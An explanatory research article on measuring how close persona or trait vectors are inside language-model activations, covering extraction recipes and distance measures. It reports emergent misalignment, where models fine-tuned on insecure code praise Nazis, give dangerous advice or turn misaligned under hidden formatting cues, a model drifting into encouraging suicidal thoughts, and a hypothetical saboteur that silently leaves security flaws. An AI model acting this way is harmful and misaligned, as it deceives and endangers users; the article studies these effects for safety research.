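# Measuring the distance between characters in a language model's activations

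## What it could mean for two characters to be close inside a model

A large language model can write as many different characters, such as a careful code reviewer or a medieval bard, depending on its instructions. As it writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which differ with the character it is playing. Researchers average these over many responses to get one vector per character, then measure the distance between vectors. Developers would like to know whether the helpful character they trained is close to a harmful one, and whether a long conversation or further training is moving the model towards it. But whether a small distance between vectors means the characters themselves are close depends on what "close" means. The word has at least three meanings, and two characters can be close in one sense but not in another.

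### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, trace what happens to a token inside a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. An embedding table turns the token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (80 of them in Llama 3 70B), and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron then works on the token's own vector and combines what is already in it. Both parts add to the vector instead of replacing it:

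new vector = old vector + attention update + perceptron update

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, a list of several thousand numbers. After the last layer, another table converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

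In Beckmann and Butlin's simplified account of how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays", attention carries the information "Michael" forward to the position of "Jordan", where perceptron layers merge the two names and retrieve what the model has stored about the man, including his sport. Attention then carries that information forward to "plays", and "basketball" becomes the likely next word. The activation at "plays" therefore holds information about Jordan as well as the word itself. An instruction at the top of a conversation to answer as a bard can reach every later token by the same route, which is why researchers would look for a character in activations.

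### Properties as directions

Most methods for finding a character in a model's activations rely on the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022, the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A direction is a unit vector v, and the dot product h · v, called the projection, measures how far an activation h extends along it. If sarcasm has a direction, sarcastic responses should project further along it than earnest ones, and adding a positive multiple of v to the activations should make the output more sarcastic.

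An older and more famous example of this idea comes from Mikolov and colleagues, who found in 2013 that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though the same offset separated male from female in both pairs. This pattern may not generalise well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors, GloVe, reached 75% accuracy on analogies of this kind but fell below 30% on a larger test.

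Their survey also recounts an experiment with a small model that Nanda and colleagues had studied, trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The experimenters fitted linear probes, classifiers that use only a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to recover the state of the board. Probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The information was in the activations both times, but the experimenters had at first mislabelled the property. Researchers could easily make a similar mistake with characters. If they find no clean direction for malice, the model may instead sort speakers by a related property, perhaps contempt for the user.

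The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, has known counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week on a circle, and several models represent the numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformers, but grants that directions approximate some human-readable properties well over a useful range. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

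Park and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under a suitable inner product (the rule that fixes lengths and angles in the space), the direction used to read a property corresponds to the vector added to change it. The proof covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, but researchers usually take character vectors from the middle of the network, where the support for this correspondence is experimental.

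Even conclusive evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that traits are directions in activation space, would not settle how to measure the distance between characters. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. This matters because stretching activation space tenfold along one axis can move two neighbouring characters far apart, even though every property that had a direction still has one and every linear probe still works after a matching adjustment.

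### Many speakers and one default

A model gets its range of speakers from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The same goes for speeches, interviews and forum quarrels. A model at this stage, called a base model, will continue as whichever speaker the text so far suggests.

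Developers then train the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and reinforce the replies they like. This stage, called post-training, produces the default Assistant, the character that answers when nobody has asked for a different one.

The persona selection model is a view about what this second stage does. According to Marks and colleagues, it refines one character out of a repertoire that pretraining had already supplied, and that character's traits then largely determine how the assistant behaves. A forum version of the essay, *the persona selection model*, spells out the mechanism. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over possible Assistants: helpful, rude, manipulative and so on. A training example in which reply y follows input x raises the weight of those who would have given that reply. Put as Bayes' rule, which the essay gives only in words,

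weight of character c after training ∝ weight before × probability that c answers x with y

The result is still a distribution, so the view does not require a single coherent Assistant that stays the same in every context. It also explains why models trained to use archaic bird names can start answering other questions as if they lived in the nineteenth century, when people used those names. Such a model might say, for instance, that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues also point out that feature dictionaries fitted to a base model's activations typically still work after post-training. They warn, though, that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make their view look better supported than it is. They do not prove that the Assistant's character accounts for everything an AI assistant does, or in particular that it is the source of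 all goal-directed behaviour.

Writers define "persona" differently. Beckmann and Butlin reserve the term for stable profiles that one can identify again in another context, so the default Assistant qualifies, but a bard who exists for one prompt may not. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use it more broadly in *The Assistant Axis*. They prompted models to play 275 roles and computed vectors for the roles the models expressed well enough, to locate the default Assistant among them.

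### The insecure-code experiment

A 2025 result from Jan Betley and colleagues made these questions urgent. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the replies did not warn them about it. The team then asked the model about subjects other than programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and what to do when bored. In some answers the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a wish to harm people. The team named this effect emergent misalignment.

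How often the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report a rate of 20% of samples on eight questions that the original team had selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the change had spread, since nobody picked those 48 questions for their results.

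Two control datasets make the experiment informative. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other, the educational control, contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational examples are harmless because bad intentions aren't needed to explain the assistant's conduct. The explanation under the persona selection model is similar. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a stranger's program is probably malicious, or at least some kind of saboteur, while someone who writes one on request for a lesson is being helpful.

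Later work found that, in at least one model, the educational framing used as a control had tied the bad behaviour to a context instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials to those questions, so that they resembled the training examples, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. In GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

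The main effect also doesn't appear in every model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance produced more of it than training on code. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested, both above 200 billion parameters, showed it in each of two training runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Narrow training can change a model's general character, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

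### Three meanings of "close"

Lu and colleagues' list of roles includes a reviewer, a bard and a saboteur. Suppose a programmer submits code for a login page with a security flaw in the password check. The reviewer finds the flaw and explains the fix. The bard finds it too, but reports it in rhyming couplets. The saboteur writes in the reviewer's dry tone, corrects two trivial faults and leaves the security flaw in place. Whether the reviewer is closer to the bard or the saboteur depends on whether we compare what they do or how they write.

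One answer is that two characters are close if they behave alike across situations. To measure this, one puts both through the same situations and scores how much their responses differ. The result depends on what the score compares. The reviewer and the saboteur are nearly identical in tone, but the reviewer is closer to the bard if the score compares whether the programmer learns of the hole. The choice of situations matters as much. A saboteur who spoils ten reviews in a thousand matches the reviewer in 99% of them, so an average would place the two close together even though the ten spoiled reviews are the ones people care about.

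Closeness can also mean that a prompt or a conversation easily moves the model from one character to the other. By this standard the bard may be close to the reviewer, however different they sound, because a single line asking for verse is usually enough to make the model switch. The saboteur's reviews read almost the same as the reviewer's, but the model may well refuse a plain request to sabotage the user's code, which would make the saboteur distant. The model can also move without anyone intending it. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B, talking with a simulated user in distress, drifted away from its default character until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

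Training can make it easy for a model to shift from one character to another, with the change barely showing in its ordinary behavior. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of one part insecure code to four parts ordinary helpful chat, it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. Instructing it to format the answer as a Python string raised that rate to 22.3%. Shifting between two characters may also be easier in one direction than the other. A model might slip from reviewer to saboteur on a small cue and need a much stronger one to return. The usual distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference.

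Two characters can also be close in training, meaning that teaching the model something while it speaks as one character changes the other too. In the insecure-code experiment, training the model narrowly to write code as a saboteur would changed how the default Assistant answered questions unrelated to programming. The educational control separates this kind of closeness from similar behavior, because the replies in the two datasets contained the same code, but the change spread much further from one than from the other. It is harder to guess how training on verse would change the reviewer. The persona selection model suggests that little besides style would change, since writing verse doesn't imply a character who hides security holes. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Hu and colleagues in which metaphorical language in the training data was enough to cause broad misalignment, so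 this prediction needs to be tested by experiment.

Testing a distance measure against one of these meanings doesn't test it against the other two. Suppose a measure places the reviewer nearer to the saboteur than to the bard, and a comparison of a thousand reviews agrees. That result supports the measure as a summary of how the characters behave on those reviews. Researchers would still have to try stray formatting instructions to learn whether one would make the model switch to sabotage. They would also have to fine-tune the model on the saboteur's code, with a matched control, and then question the reviewer to learn whether the training had spoiled it.

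## Turning a character into a vector

When a model answers as a saboteur, its activation at any one token reflects the programming language under discussion, the grammar of the sentence and the likely next word, as well as the character. Researchers therefore average over many responses and usually subtract the average of a comparison set. A simplified sum shows why. Suppose that when character c answers question q, the activation is

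h(c, q) = part common to all responses + effect of q + effect of c + noise

Averaging over many questions reduces the noise. Subtracting a second average, taken over the same questions, cancels the common part and the effect of the questions. This leaves the effect of the character c and of anything that accompanied it in every response, such as the bard's rhymes. Real activations aren't exact sums of these parts, but many of the errors in character vectors occur because one of these cancellations fails.

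### Averaging what the model writes in character

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues start from a plain-language description of a trait, such as "evil". The description yields pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its absence, and a set of questions that should bring it out, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow this protocol with five pairs of instructions and 20 questions per trait. The model answers each question under both kinds of instruction. A second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the experimenters discard answers that fail on either. They average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, at one layer, and compute

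trait vector = mean over answers with the trait − mean over answers without it

This vector runs from the harmless character to the evil one, and the default Assistant may lie anywhere between them. The vector's length is therefore not the distance from the Assistant to an evil character.

To build role vectors, Lu and colleagues had a language model write five system prompts (instructions placed ahead of the conversation) for each of the 275 roles. They collected 1,200 responses per role by pairing each prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. A judge sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI but shows some of the role) and no role-play. They dropped the responses with no role-play. For the full and partial groups separately, they averaged the middle-layer activations over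 all response tokens wherever a group had at least ten responses. This produced 377 to 463 vectors, depending on the model. They collected 1,200 responses from the default Assistant in the same way, using four bland system prompts and no system prompt.

A role vector is a plain average, so it still contains everything that all responses have in common. The team removes this shared part later, by subtracting the mean of all roles or comparing the roles with the default Assistant.

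Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, subtract the baseline question by question. They gave models about 2,000 characters, three quarters of them short profiles such as a conflict-averse pediatrician and the rest taken from literature. Each character answered 40 open-ended questions adapted from personality questionnaires. The team recorded the activation at the last token of each response, and again when the model answered the same question with no character assigned:

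character vector = average over 40 questions of (activation with the character − activation without)

They then compressed the vectors from about 4,096 numbers to between 200 and 500, keeping 99% of the variance. They did not use a judge to check that the model played the character.

### Keeping the words fixed

In all of these recipes the character and its baseline write different words. A vector for the bard will partly reflect the vocabulary of verse, and it is hard to say how much of it reflects the speaker. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids this by having the model read one response twice:

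1. The model writes a response under a neutral prompt that names no speaker.
2. It reads that response after a prompt describing the writer as someone who gives dangerously reckless guidance, and Nadaf averages the activations over the response tokens.
3. It reads the same response after a prompt describing a carefully cautious writer, and Nadaf averages again.
4. Nadaf subtracts the second average from the first.

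Comparing the token IDs confirms that the response is identical in both readings, so the difference can't come from what the response says. It can still come from the wording and length of the descriptions, because attention can carry information from them to every later token. Part of the difference may also reflect a mismatch between the description and the response, as when a sensible answer is attributed to a reckless writer.

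The bigger drawback is that the model never acts as either character. As Nadaf points out, the vector shows that the model encodes what it was told about the speaker, but only a separate experiment can show that the model would behave accordingly.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure activations before the model writes anything. They place a system prompt before each of 10,000 texts from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and record the activation at the final input token. The vector for that prompt is the average of these 10,000 activations. They compute the default Assistant's vector from the same texts without a system prompt.

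This takes little compute because the model generates nothing, and it tests every prompt on the same topics. In a chat format, the final input token is normally the same each time too, because it belongs to the fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn. But a saboteur may differ from the reviewer only when there is code to sabotage, and many web pages contain none, so an average over them may miss the difference. The team also doesn't subtract a baseline before comparing directions. In one of their experiments, a prompt for a playful mentor had a cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) of only 0.0221 from the default, probably because the part common to all prompts dominates both vectors.

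| Recipe | What the model does | Where researchers read the activation | Baseline | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Answers questions under opposite instructions | Mean over response tokens | Answers without the trait | Judge scores trait and coherence |
| Lu and colleagues | Answers 240 questions in a role | Mean over response tokens | None in the role vector itself | Judge grades the role-play |
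| Nadaf | Reads one response under two descriptions | Mean over response tokens | The opposite description | Check that the tokens match |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reads 10,000 web texts under a prompt | Final input token | None in the prompt vector itself | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Answers 40 questions in character | Last response token | Same question, no character | None |

### Which token and which layer

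Averaging over a whole response keeps noise low by using many activations, and it covers everything the character did, but it also picks up every word choice. Using only the last token's activation avoids some of this, since attention can gather information about the whole response there. However, with 40 questions, each character's vector then comes from only 40 activations. The last token may also be a full stop, or an arbitrary word if a length limit cut the response short, so a difference in how two characters end their answers could look like a difference in character.

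*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) compared several positions within the prompt for an assistant told to use emoji. Averaging over the whole input gave steadier control over the model's output than using the last input token or only the tokens of the instruction. The comparison covered one simple persona at one layer, and it judged positions by how well they worked for steering, so the best position for measuring the distance between two characters may be different.

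In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) looked for the layer where adding a trait vector raised the trait most. It was usually layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so layer numbers also can't simply be carried over from one model to another.

Xu and colleagues instead chose the layer at which distance best matched behaviour. Using 200 characters set aside for this choice, they checked how often a character that behaved similarly was also nearer in activations than one that behaved differently. They chose layer 16 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layer 14 for Mistral-7B. This is a sensible way to pick a layer for predicting behaviour, but because the layer was selected for high agreement, the agreement they later report might be higher than a researcher would find at a layer fixed beforehand.

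Lu and colleagues use the middle layer for most of their analyses. Zhao and colleagues average distances over a band of layers, and Nadaf pools 24 of the model's 48 layers. Pooling makes a result less dependent on the choice of a single layer, but it can dilute a difference that appears clearly in only a few layers.

### Topic, style and the form of the prompt

Lu and colleagues found that the axes along which their roles differ account for only 19–34% of the variance in activations across ordinary chat responses, and they suggest that much of the rest comes from content and syntax. Asking every character the same questions is the main safeguard against mistaking topic for character.

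Filtering the responses can undo that safeguard. If the judge accepts only ten of a role's 1,200 responses, those ten may all be about the few subjects that brought the role out, while the Assistant's average still covers all 240 questions. The difference between the two averages would then partly reflect topic. Researchers could avoid this by comparing only the questions for which both the role and the Assistant have a usable response.

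The vector for a trait depends on the form of the prompt used to extract it, even when the trait is meant to be the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an "evil" vector from the base model OLMo-3 7B in three ways. In the first, the model read a description of a malicious man called Alex and continued a sentence about what he would do. In the second, it wrote Alex's next line in a dialogue, and in the third, it continued a story. The cosine similarity between any two of the resulting vectors was below 0.5, an angle of more than 60 degrees. Random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular, so the vectors are much more similar than chance would produce, but they are still far from sharing a single direction for evil.

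Replacing the judge with another model hardly changed the vector for each format (the cosines were 0.93 or higher), so the choice of judge doesn't explain the disagreement. Small samples might explain some of it, because only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the filter, compared with 72% of the description pairs.

The three vectors nevertheless had similar effects. The team added each one to the model's activations in all three formats and scored the output for evil on a 100-point scale. Scores rose by 4 to 26 points, and the increase was statistically significant in all nine combinations except the dialogue vector tested on stories. The story vector even worked better on dialogue than the dialogue vector did. The kind of evil differed between vectors, though, and sadism, for instance, became very rare with the dialogue vector.

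If a researcher extracts the saboteur's vector from a story and the reviewer's from a chat, the distance between them will reflect the difference in format as well as in character. Distances are comparable only when the researcher computes every vector the same way, and a ranking of distances is more convincing if it also holds in another format.

### Traits the model acts and traits it refuses to show

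A judge can catch responses in which the model declines to play the saboteur. If the experimenter averaged over those responses, the result would be a vector for declining. However, the judge reads only the text, so it can confirm that an answer looks malicious but can't determine whether the model is obediently playing a villain or would do harm unasked.

The baseline determines how much of this play-acting stays in the vector. In the recipe from Chen and colleagues, the model follows an instruction about its character on both sides of the comparison, so the effect of obeying such an instruction should largely cancel. With a no-character baseline, that effect remains, and all characters, even virtuous ones, may move away from the default in a shared direction that reflects playing any part at all. With either baseline, the trait being measured is still an acted one. Researchers have to test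 both a model that sabotages code on request and one that does so because of fine-tuning to find out whether they resemble each other.

The standard recipe doesn't produce a vector for some traits. Zeng and colleagues assembled 53 traits, covering therapists, schoolteachers, AI agents and general personality, and tried the recipe on two chat models. They scored how strongly each model showed a trait unprompted, and how much the score rose when they added the trait's vector. They called a trait natural if it started at 70 or more out of 100 and gained no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They called a trait intractable if it started low and barely moved, or if the recipe gave no usable contrast.

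Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and one intractable one. Excluding "evil", gpt-oss-20b had 18 steerable traits, 29 natural ones and five intractable ones. The model refused to produce any examples when its system prompt contained the word "evil", so the team had nothing to average on one side of the subtraction. They did get a working vector from a related fine-tuned model, so a refusal that blocks the measurement doesn't show that the model lacks the direction.

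Natural traits are harder to test and to capture in a vector. All nine agentic traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. A trait that starts at 95 can gain only five points, so a small gain is weak evidence that no direction exists. Telling an already resourceful model to be resourceful also changes little, so the vector mostly reflects what happens when the model is told not to be. The standard recipe may therefore describe a departure from the default Assistant's traits better than the traits themselves.

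These counts are less reliable because the judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study, and the team didn't check how much a random vector of the same length would change the scores. Moving the 10-point cutoff to 5 or 15 also relabelled up to ten traits per model. These problems don't affect the finding about the refusal to produce "evil" examples.

### How early the vectors appear

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working trait vectors from OLMo-3 7B after 0.22% of pretraining, which suggests that post-training didn't create these characters. They looked for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 copies of the model saved during pretraining. The "evil" vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end. Each direction may exist earlier than these results show, because the method needs coherent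 text that shows the trait, and the model may not yet be able to write it.

The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. This supports the persona selection model's claim that post-training draws on characters the base model already had. Results from a second model, Apertus-8B, were mostly similar, but its "evil" vectors from the first 13 trillion of 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version. In both models, sadism became more common in the "evil" texts as pretraining went on, so "evil" vectors from different stages were based on somewhat different characters.

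These vectors came from text about Alex, in which the model was mostly describing an evil man in the third person. The resulting direction still made a chat assistant's own answers more evil, so it may represent evil in the text generally, whoever is responsible for it. This is a drawback for measuring characters, because a reviewer who describes a saboteur's tricks to warn the user could then look a little like a saboteur.

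Lu and colleagues found related evidence in Gemma 2 27B. They ran the base version over responses that the chat version had written, and the main axes along which the roles differed were nearly the same as in the chat version. Here too, the base model only read the characters rather than playing them. Nadaf extracted vectors only from a chat model, which leaves open whether the structure came from pretraining or post-training.

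### When one direction is too little

A trait vector reduces a character to one direction. If sadistic villains and calculating villains differ from the Assistant in different ways, their average may describe neither well. Some researchers therefore use a subspace instead, which is the set of all combinations of several directions.

Malik and ElSherief build theirs by iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. They gave two models 350 mathematics problems, with and without an instruction such as to write only in capitals or to sound frustrated, and averaged the activations over each input. A linear classifier then learns a direction w that separates the two groups. The method removes that direction from every activation,

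h → h − (h · w / |w|²) w

and trains a new classifier on what is left. It stops when the classifier can do no better than guess. The directions collected on the way form the persona subspace. At layer 20, the six personas took 18 to 23 directions in Llama3-8B and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The method keeps any direction that helps the classifier, however small its effect, so these numbers don't mean that a frustrated assistant has some 20 separate traits. For the emoji persona, amplifying the first direction alone produced an average of 9.5 emoji per answer, and amplifying all 22 produced 13.5. The averaged activations also include the instruction's tokens, so the classifier may partly be detecting the word "emoji" rather than a manner of speaking.

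Nadaf gets a much smaller figure by finding the directions that account for most of the difference between the two readings. Twelve prompts at 24 layers give 288 difference vectors for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Nadaf keeps the four strongest directions per domain, but the variation among these is concentrated in about two.

Subspaces also allow a direct test of whether a supposed character is only a style. Two subspaces with k directions each have k principal angles θ between them, and their overlap is

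overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Nadaf built control subspaces in the same way from pairs of styles, such as formal and casual, and from pairs of topics. The reckless-versus-cautious subspaces of different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, against less than 0.001 for random ones. That looks impressive until one sees that the style subspaces overlapped by 0.80. A casual tone is much the same in medicine as in code, so a high overlap across domains can't by itself distinguish character from style.

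Nadaf therefore combined the domains into eight directions for each kind of contrast and compared character with style directly. Character had an overlap of 0.18 with style and 0.10 with topic. Most of the character subspace lies outside the other two, but the overlap with style is over 100 times the chance level. This overlap may come from the model's expectation of how a reckless person writes. It can't come from the style of the response itself, since the words were identical in both readings. The result comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model, and a different selection of styles could have captured more of the character subspace.

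One direction may be enough to estimate how far a reply leans towards sabotage, but removing every trace of a character is much harder. After Malik and ElSherief removed all their directions from Llama3-8B, linear classifiers identified the persona at close to the chance rate of 50%, but non-linear ones still identified it 63–79% of the time.

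## Choosing a distance and deciding what counts as near

Comparing two character vectors takes a single formula, but the common formulas can disagree about which of two characters is nearer to a third. A made-up example with only three numbers per vector is enough to show this:

A = (10, 1, 0), B = (10, 0, 1), C = (10, −1, 0)

The first number represents what all characters in this model share. The second measures caution, with A cautious and C reckless. The third measures a taste for verse, which only B has.

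### Length and angle

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points x and y:

d(x, y) = |x − y| = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …)

A is 1.41 from B and 2 from C, so B is nearer. Using the formula means assuming that one unit of difference matters equally in every direction and that a straight line is the right path. Some researchers instead measure along a curved surface fitted to the characters.

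Euclidean distances also have no common scale across models. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean late-layer activation length of 39.6 in Llama-3.1-8B and 783.2 in Qwen-3-8B. A distance of 20 would be large in the first model and small in the second.

Cosine similarity removes length and compares only direction:

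cos(x, y) = x · y / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, which makes it easier to compare layers or models with different scales. But it also means that a mildly reckless character and a wildly reckless one have a cosine of 1 if their vectors point the same way. In the example, the cosine is 0.990 for A and B and 0.980 for A and C. B is still nearer to A than C is, but all three characters look practically the same because the shared 10 dominates every vector.

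Centring subtracts the average activation over a large cast of characters, which removes a shared component that can push every cosine towards 1. Suppose the average is (10, 0, 0) and three characters have activations A = (10, 1, 0), B = (10, 0, 1) and C = (10, −1, 0). The cosine is about 0.99 between A and B and 0.98 between A and C. Centring leaves A = (0, 1, 0), B = (0, 0, 1) and C = (0, −1, 0), and the cosines become 0 and −1, so A and B now look unrelated and A and C look like opposites. The Euclidean distances don't change, because a vector subtracted from both activations cancels in their difference. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* makes the general point that adding one fixed vector to every activation can change raw cosines but not cosines taken after centring.

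Centred cosines depend on which characters are included, however. If a researcher had only these three characters, their mean would be (10, 0, ⅓), and the cosines would be −0.32 for A and B and −0.80 for A and C. Subtracting the mean accounts for some of that negativity. Vectors centred on their own mean must sum to zero, so if n of them have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(n − 1). This average is −0.5 for three characters and −0.004 for 275. A negative cosine in a small set is therefore weak evidence that two characters are opposites.

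Some researchers ignore the sign of the cosine. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) builds directions for eight reasoning personas, such as a planner and a verifier, and defines the distance between two of them as 1 − |cos|. After centring, this formula gives a distance of 0 between A, the cautious character, and C, the reckless one. It gives the maximum distance of 1 between A and B, which merely differ in an unrelated trait.

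Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores sign. This suits their question of how many different directions the eight personas span, because a direction and its reverse lie on the same line. But readers can't tell from the average distance of 0.25 between solver and verifier whether those two personas are alike or opposed. Anyone looking for harmful characters near the Assistant needs the sign to make that distinction.

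### Deciding which differences matter

A researcher who cares about one property can ignore all the others and compare projections along a unit vector v:

difference in projection = |(x − y) · v|

A is 1 from B along both the caution and verse axes, but it is 2 from C along the caution axis and 0 from C along the verse axis. The formula assumes that v represents the property and that nothing outside v matters. Two characters can have the same projection and still differ in every other way.

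Mahalanobis distance keeps all the directions but scales each by how much the data vary along it:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each entry and how the entries vary together. If they vary independently, the formula simply divides each difference by that entry's standard deviation before computing the Euclidean distance. Suppose that across the model's ordinary responses, caution has a variance of 4 and verse a variance of 0.25. (The first entry doesn't matter here, since the three characters agree on it.) Then

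A to B: √(1²/4 + 1²/0.25) = 2.06

A to C: √(2²/4) = 1

C is now nearer to A, because the model's caution varies so much between responses that the gap between A and C is only one standard deviation, whereas even a small shift towards verse is unusual.

This assumes that a difference matters in proportion to how rare it is. The assumption is sensible when the high-variance directions reflect topic or grammar, which a researcher wants to play down. It could be a serious mistake when one of them reflects recklessness, which can do harm even if it is common.

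Mahalanobis distance solves one problem mentioned earlier. Stretching activation space along one axis can change Euclidean distances and cosines, but it doesn't change Mahalanobis distance, because the variance along that axis grows to match.

This only works with a good covariance estimate, which is hard to get in several thousand dimensions. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses the angular version of the measure, a cosine with Σ⁻¹ inserted into each dot product. It estimates Σ from 600 activations per layer and adds 0.001 to every variance so that the matrix can be inverted. But 600 points can vary around their mean in at most 599 directions. In every other direction, the estimated variance is just the added 0.001, so the result may depend heavily on that arbitrary constant.

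Estimating Σ from the character vectors themselves is worse. For A, B and C, the variances are ⅔ for caution and 2/9 for verse, and every pair ends up exactly √6 (about 2.45) apart. The same happens whenever there are fewer characters than dimensions and none is redundant: scaling by their own covariance makes all the distances equal. The researcher has to estimate the covariance from a much larger set of activations or reduce the number of dimensions first. Herrmann and colleagues reduce the dimensions, rescaling only the eight projections onto their persona directions with a covariance computed over all the tokens in their dataset.

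| Measure | A to B | A to C | Nearer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 2 | B |
| Raw cosine | 0.990 | 0.980 | B |
| Cosine after subtracting (10, 0, 0) | 0 | −1 | B |
| 1 − \|cos\| after the same subtraction | 1 | 0 | C |
| Difference in caution | 1 | 2 | B |
| Difference in verse | 1 | 0 | C |
| Mahalanobis, variances 4 and 0.25 | 2.06 | 1 | C |
| Mahalanobis, covariance of A, B and C | 2.45 | 2.45 | Neither |

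For characters that need several directions each, researchers compare subspaces. To compute the overlap defined earlier, one writes k perpendicular unit vectors from each subspace as the columns of two matrices, U and V:

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of UᵀV) / k

With one direction per subspace, the overlap is the squared cosine, so a cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and the sign is lost again. The formula gives every direction in the subspace equal weight, even if one accounts for most of the character. It also can't distinguish two characters at different places in the same subspace, such as A and C, which both lie on the caution axis.

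### The causal inner product

None of these formulas comes from the model itself, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training doesn't supply one, at least at the output. A model's probability for the next word y depends on the dot product of two vectors: the final activation λ, which summarises the text so far, and a stored vector γ for the word. Take any invertible matrix M and replace

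γ → Mγ, λ → (Mᵀ)⁻¹λ

All the dot products between λ and γ stay the same, and so do the model's predictions, but the angles between the word vectors can change almost arbitrarily. Training depends on the vectors only through the predictions, so it gives no reason to expect ordinary cosines between word vectors to be meaningful.

Park and colleagues therefore add a principle of their own. Concepts that can vary freely of each other should be at right angles. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They call an inner product with this property causal. To find one, they assume that learning one such property of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals little about the other. This leads to

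⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. It is the same idea as Mahalanobis distance, with words in place of activations. Strictly, their theorem allows a whole family of inner products, and they picked the simplest member because they had no principle for choosing among them.

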